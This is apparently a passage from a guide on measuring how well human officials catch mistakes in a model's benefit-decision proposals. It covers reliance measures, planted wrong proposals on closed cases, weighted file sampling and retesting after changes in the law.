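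Groups of claimants need separate results for the same reason. In Dane County, unnecessary demands for cash under the recommendations alone would have been especially common for non-white people. Differences between groups are harder to establish when a group is small. Grimon and Mills found smaller differences in harm between groups of children when workers had the score, but these results were not statistically significant, and only about 4 per cent of the children were Black. To learn how its program treats a small group, an office has to include extra cases from that group. It should also separate mistakes that cost claimants money from mistakes that overpay them, because a program can reduce one kind while increasing the other.

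### Measuring reliance

The shares *a* and *c* describe final decisions, so they do not show whether the program changed anyone's mind. An official who corrects a wrong proposal may have known the answer before seeing it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of reliance, some of which also use the decision the person made before seeing the advice. The table explains four of them.

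| Measure | Calculation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | Includes people who agreed from the start |
| Switch fraction | Changes to match the advice ÷ all initial disagreements | Counts changes for the worse as well as for the better |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice | Leaves out wrong advice |
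| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice | Leaves out right advice |

Suppose officials first decide the 100 cases with wrong proposals unaided and get 40 right. After seeing the proposals, they keep 25 of those right answers, abandon 15, and correct 5 of their wrong ones. They finish with 30 right decisions, so *c* is still 0.30, but their relative self-reliance is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5 per cent. The office now knows that the proposals led officials to abandon 15 right answers. Showing the proposal later or without a recommendation might prevent some of these losses, whereas more training in the law probably would not.

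Campagner and colleagues applied such measures to four medical studies. Radiologists agreed with the advice on 71 per cent of knee scans, and orthopaedists on 72 per cent of spinal X-rays. Yet the advice doubled the odds of a right answer in the X-ray study and raised them by only 6 per cent in the knee study, where the radiologists often stuck to wrong first answers. The X-ray result is rough because only seven doctors took part, each seeing 12 images.

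The researchers also combine the patterns into a single score for appropriate reliance. Someone who was right, saw correct advice and kept their answer counts towards this score only if their confidence rose. That suits a study of a program's influence, but it makes the score a poor target for a benefits office. The separate counts are more useful there, because a right decision is just as good if the official was already sure of it.

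### Planting wrong proposals

Reviewers can find wrong proposals in ordinary files, but a good model produces few. The office can collect evidence on *c* faster by planting wrong proposals and counting how many its officials catch. Three of the four medical studies did much the same, using past cases and simulated advice that was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking human reviewers.

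The office should run the test on copies of closed cases with a settled answer and make sure that the test decisions cannot reach the payment system. That way, no claimant can lose money because an official misses a wrong proposal from the model. Officials should know that such tests take place, but not which proposals are wrong. If an official misses one, the office should improve the screens or training before it considers blaming the official.

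The mistakes should resemble the program's real ones. For the woman's file, one version might add another person's wages to her income and another might leave out the letter about her sick child. Officials will probably notice the added wages more often than the missing letter, so a catch rate based mainly on such visible mistakes would make the office too confident.

Most of the proposals in the test should be right, because otherwise officials will become unusually suspicious, as participants in the immigration experiment may have been. The right proposals also provide the figure for *a*. But a realistic share of right proposals makes the test long. If one proposal in ten is wrong, 100 planted mistakes require 1,000 test cases, which would take 200 hours at 12 minutes each.

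If officials catch 30 of 100 planted mistakes, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 22 to 40 per cent. With *p* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.97, the office would get between 895 and 913 decisions right per 1,000, so it could not tell whether its officials improve on accepting every proposal. The interval would be wider if only a few officials took the test, because one careless or very careful person would affect many of the results. The test would still show that officials miss most of the mistakes, which should worry any office that describes them as its safeguard.

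In a test that uses closed cases, the official cannot telephone the claimant, so the test may underestimate how many mistakes officials would catch in practice, especially mistakes about how people live.

### Appeals and sampled files

Once the program is in use, appeals are the most convenient way to learn about mistakes, but they are misleading. A claimant who receives too much money has no reason to appeal, and one who receives too little may not notice, may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. Suppose 40 of the 97 wrong decisions in the example favour the claimant and the other 57 do not. If one in ten of the people who lost money appeals, the office will learn of about six of the 97 mistakes.

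Changes in the number of appeals are also hard to interpret. The number may fall because decisions have improved or because a language model has started to write more convincing letters. A successful appeal does not always reveal a mistake, since the claimant may have won with new evidence.

The office therefore needs to sample files at random, whether or not anyone complained about them. The sample should include both changed and accepted proposals, and the office must weight the results. Suppose that reviewers read all 57 changed decisions and 100 of the 943 accepted ones, and find 27 mistakes among the changed decisions and 7 among the accepted ones. Each accepted file in the sample stands for 9.43 files, so the estimate is 27 + 7 × 9.43, or about 93 wrong decisions in 1,000. If the office divided the 34 mistakes by the 157 files instead, it would report an error rate of 22 per cent, more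 than twice the weighted estimate.

### When the law changes

A change in the law can suddenly make a good model less accurate. If *p* falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while officials behave as before, the office gets 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.836, or 836 decisions in 1,000, right. Officials now correct 60 mistakes instead of 30, but they let 140 through instead of 70. An override rate that stays the same after a major reform is therefore a warning sign.

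MYCIN's developers recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after every change to the program, because a new rule can spoil results that were right. An office can do the same after a change in the law or a supplier's update, but it first has to correct the answers in the library. Suppose the legislature extends the earnings allowance from parents of children under five to parents of children under seven. The answer for a parent with a six-year-old has to change, but not the answer for a parent with an eight-year-old. Claims for months before the reform may still fall under the old rule, so the library needs examples of those too.

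Running the library again tests only the program. Officials may also keep applying the old rule out of habit, so a proposal based on it will look familiar to them. To find out whether they notice the error, the office can plant a few such proposals in the next round of closed cases.
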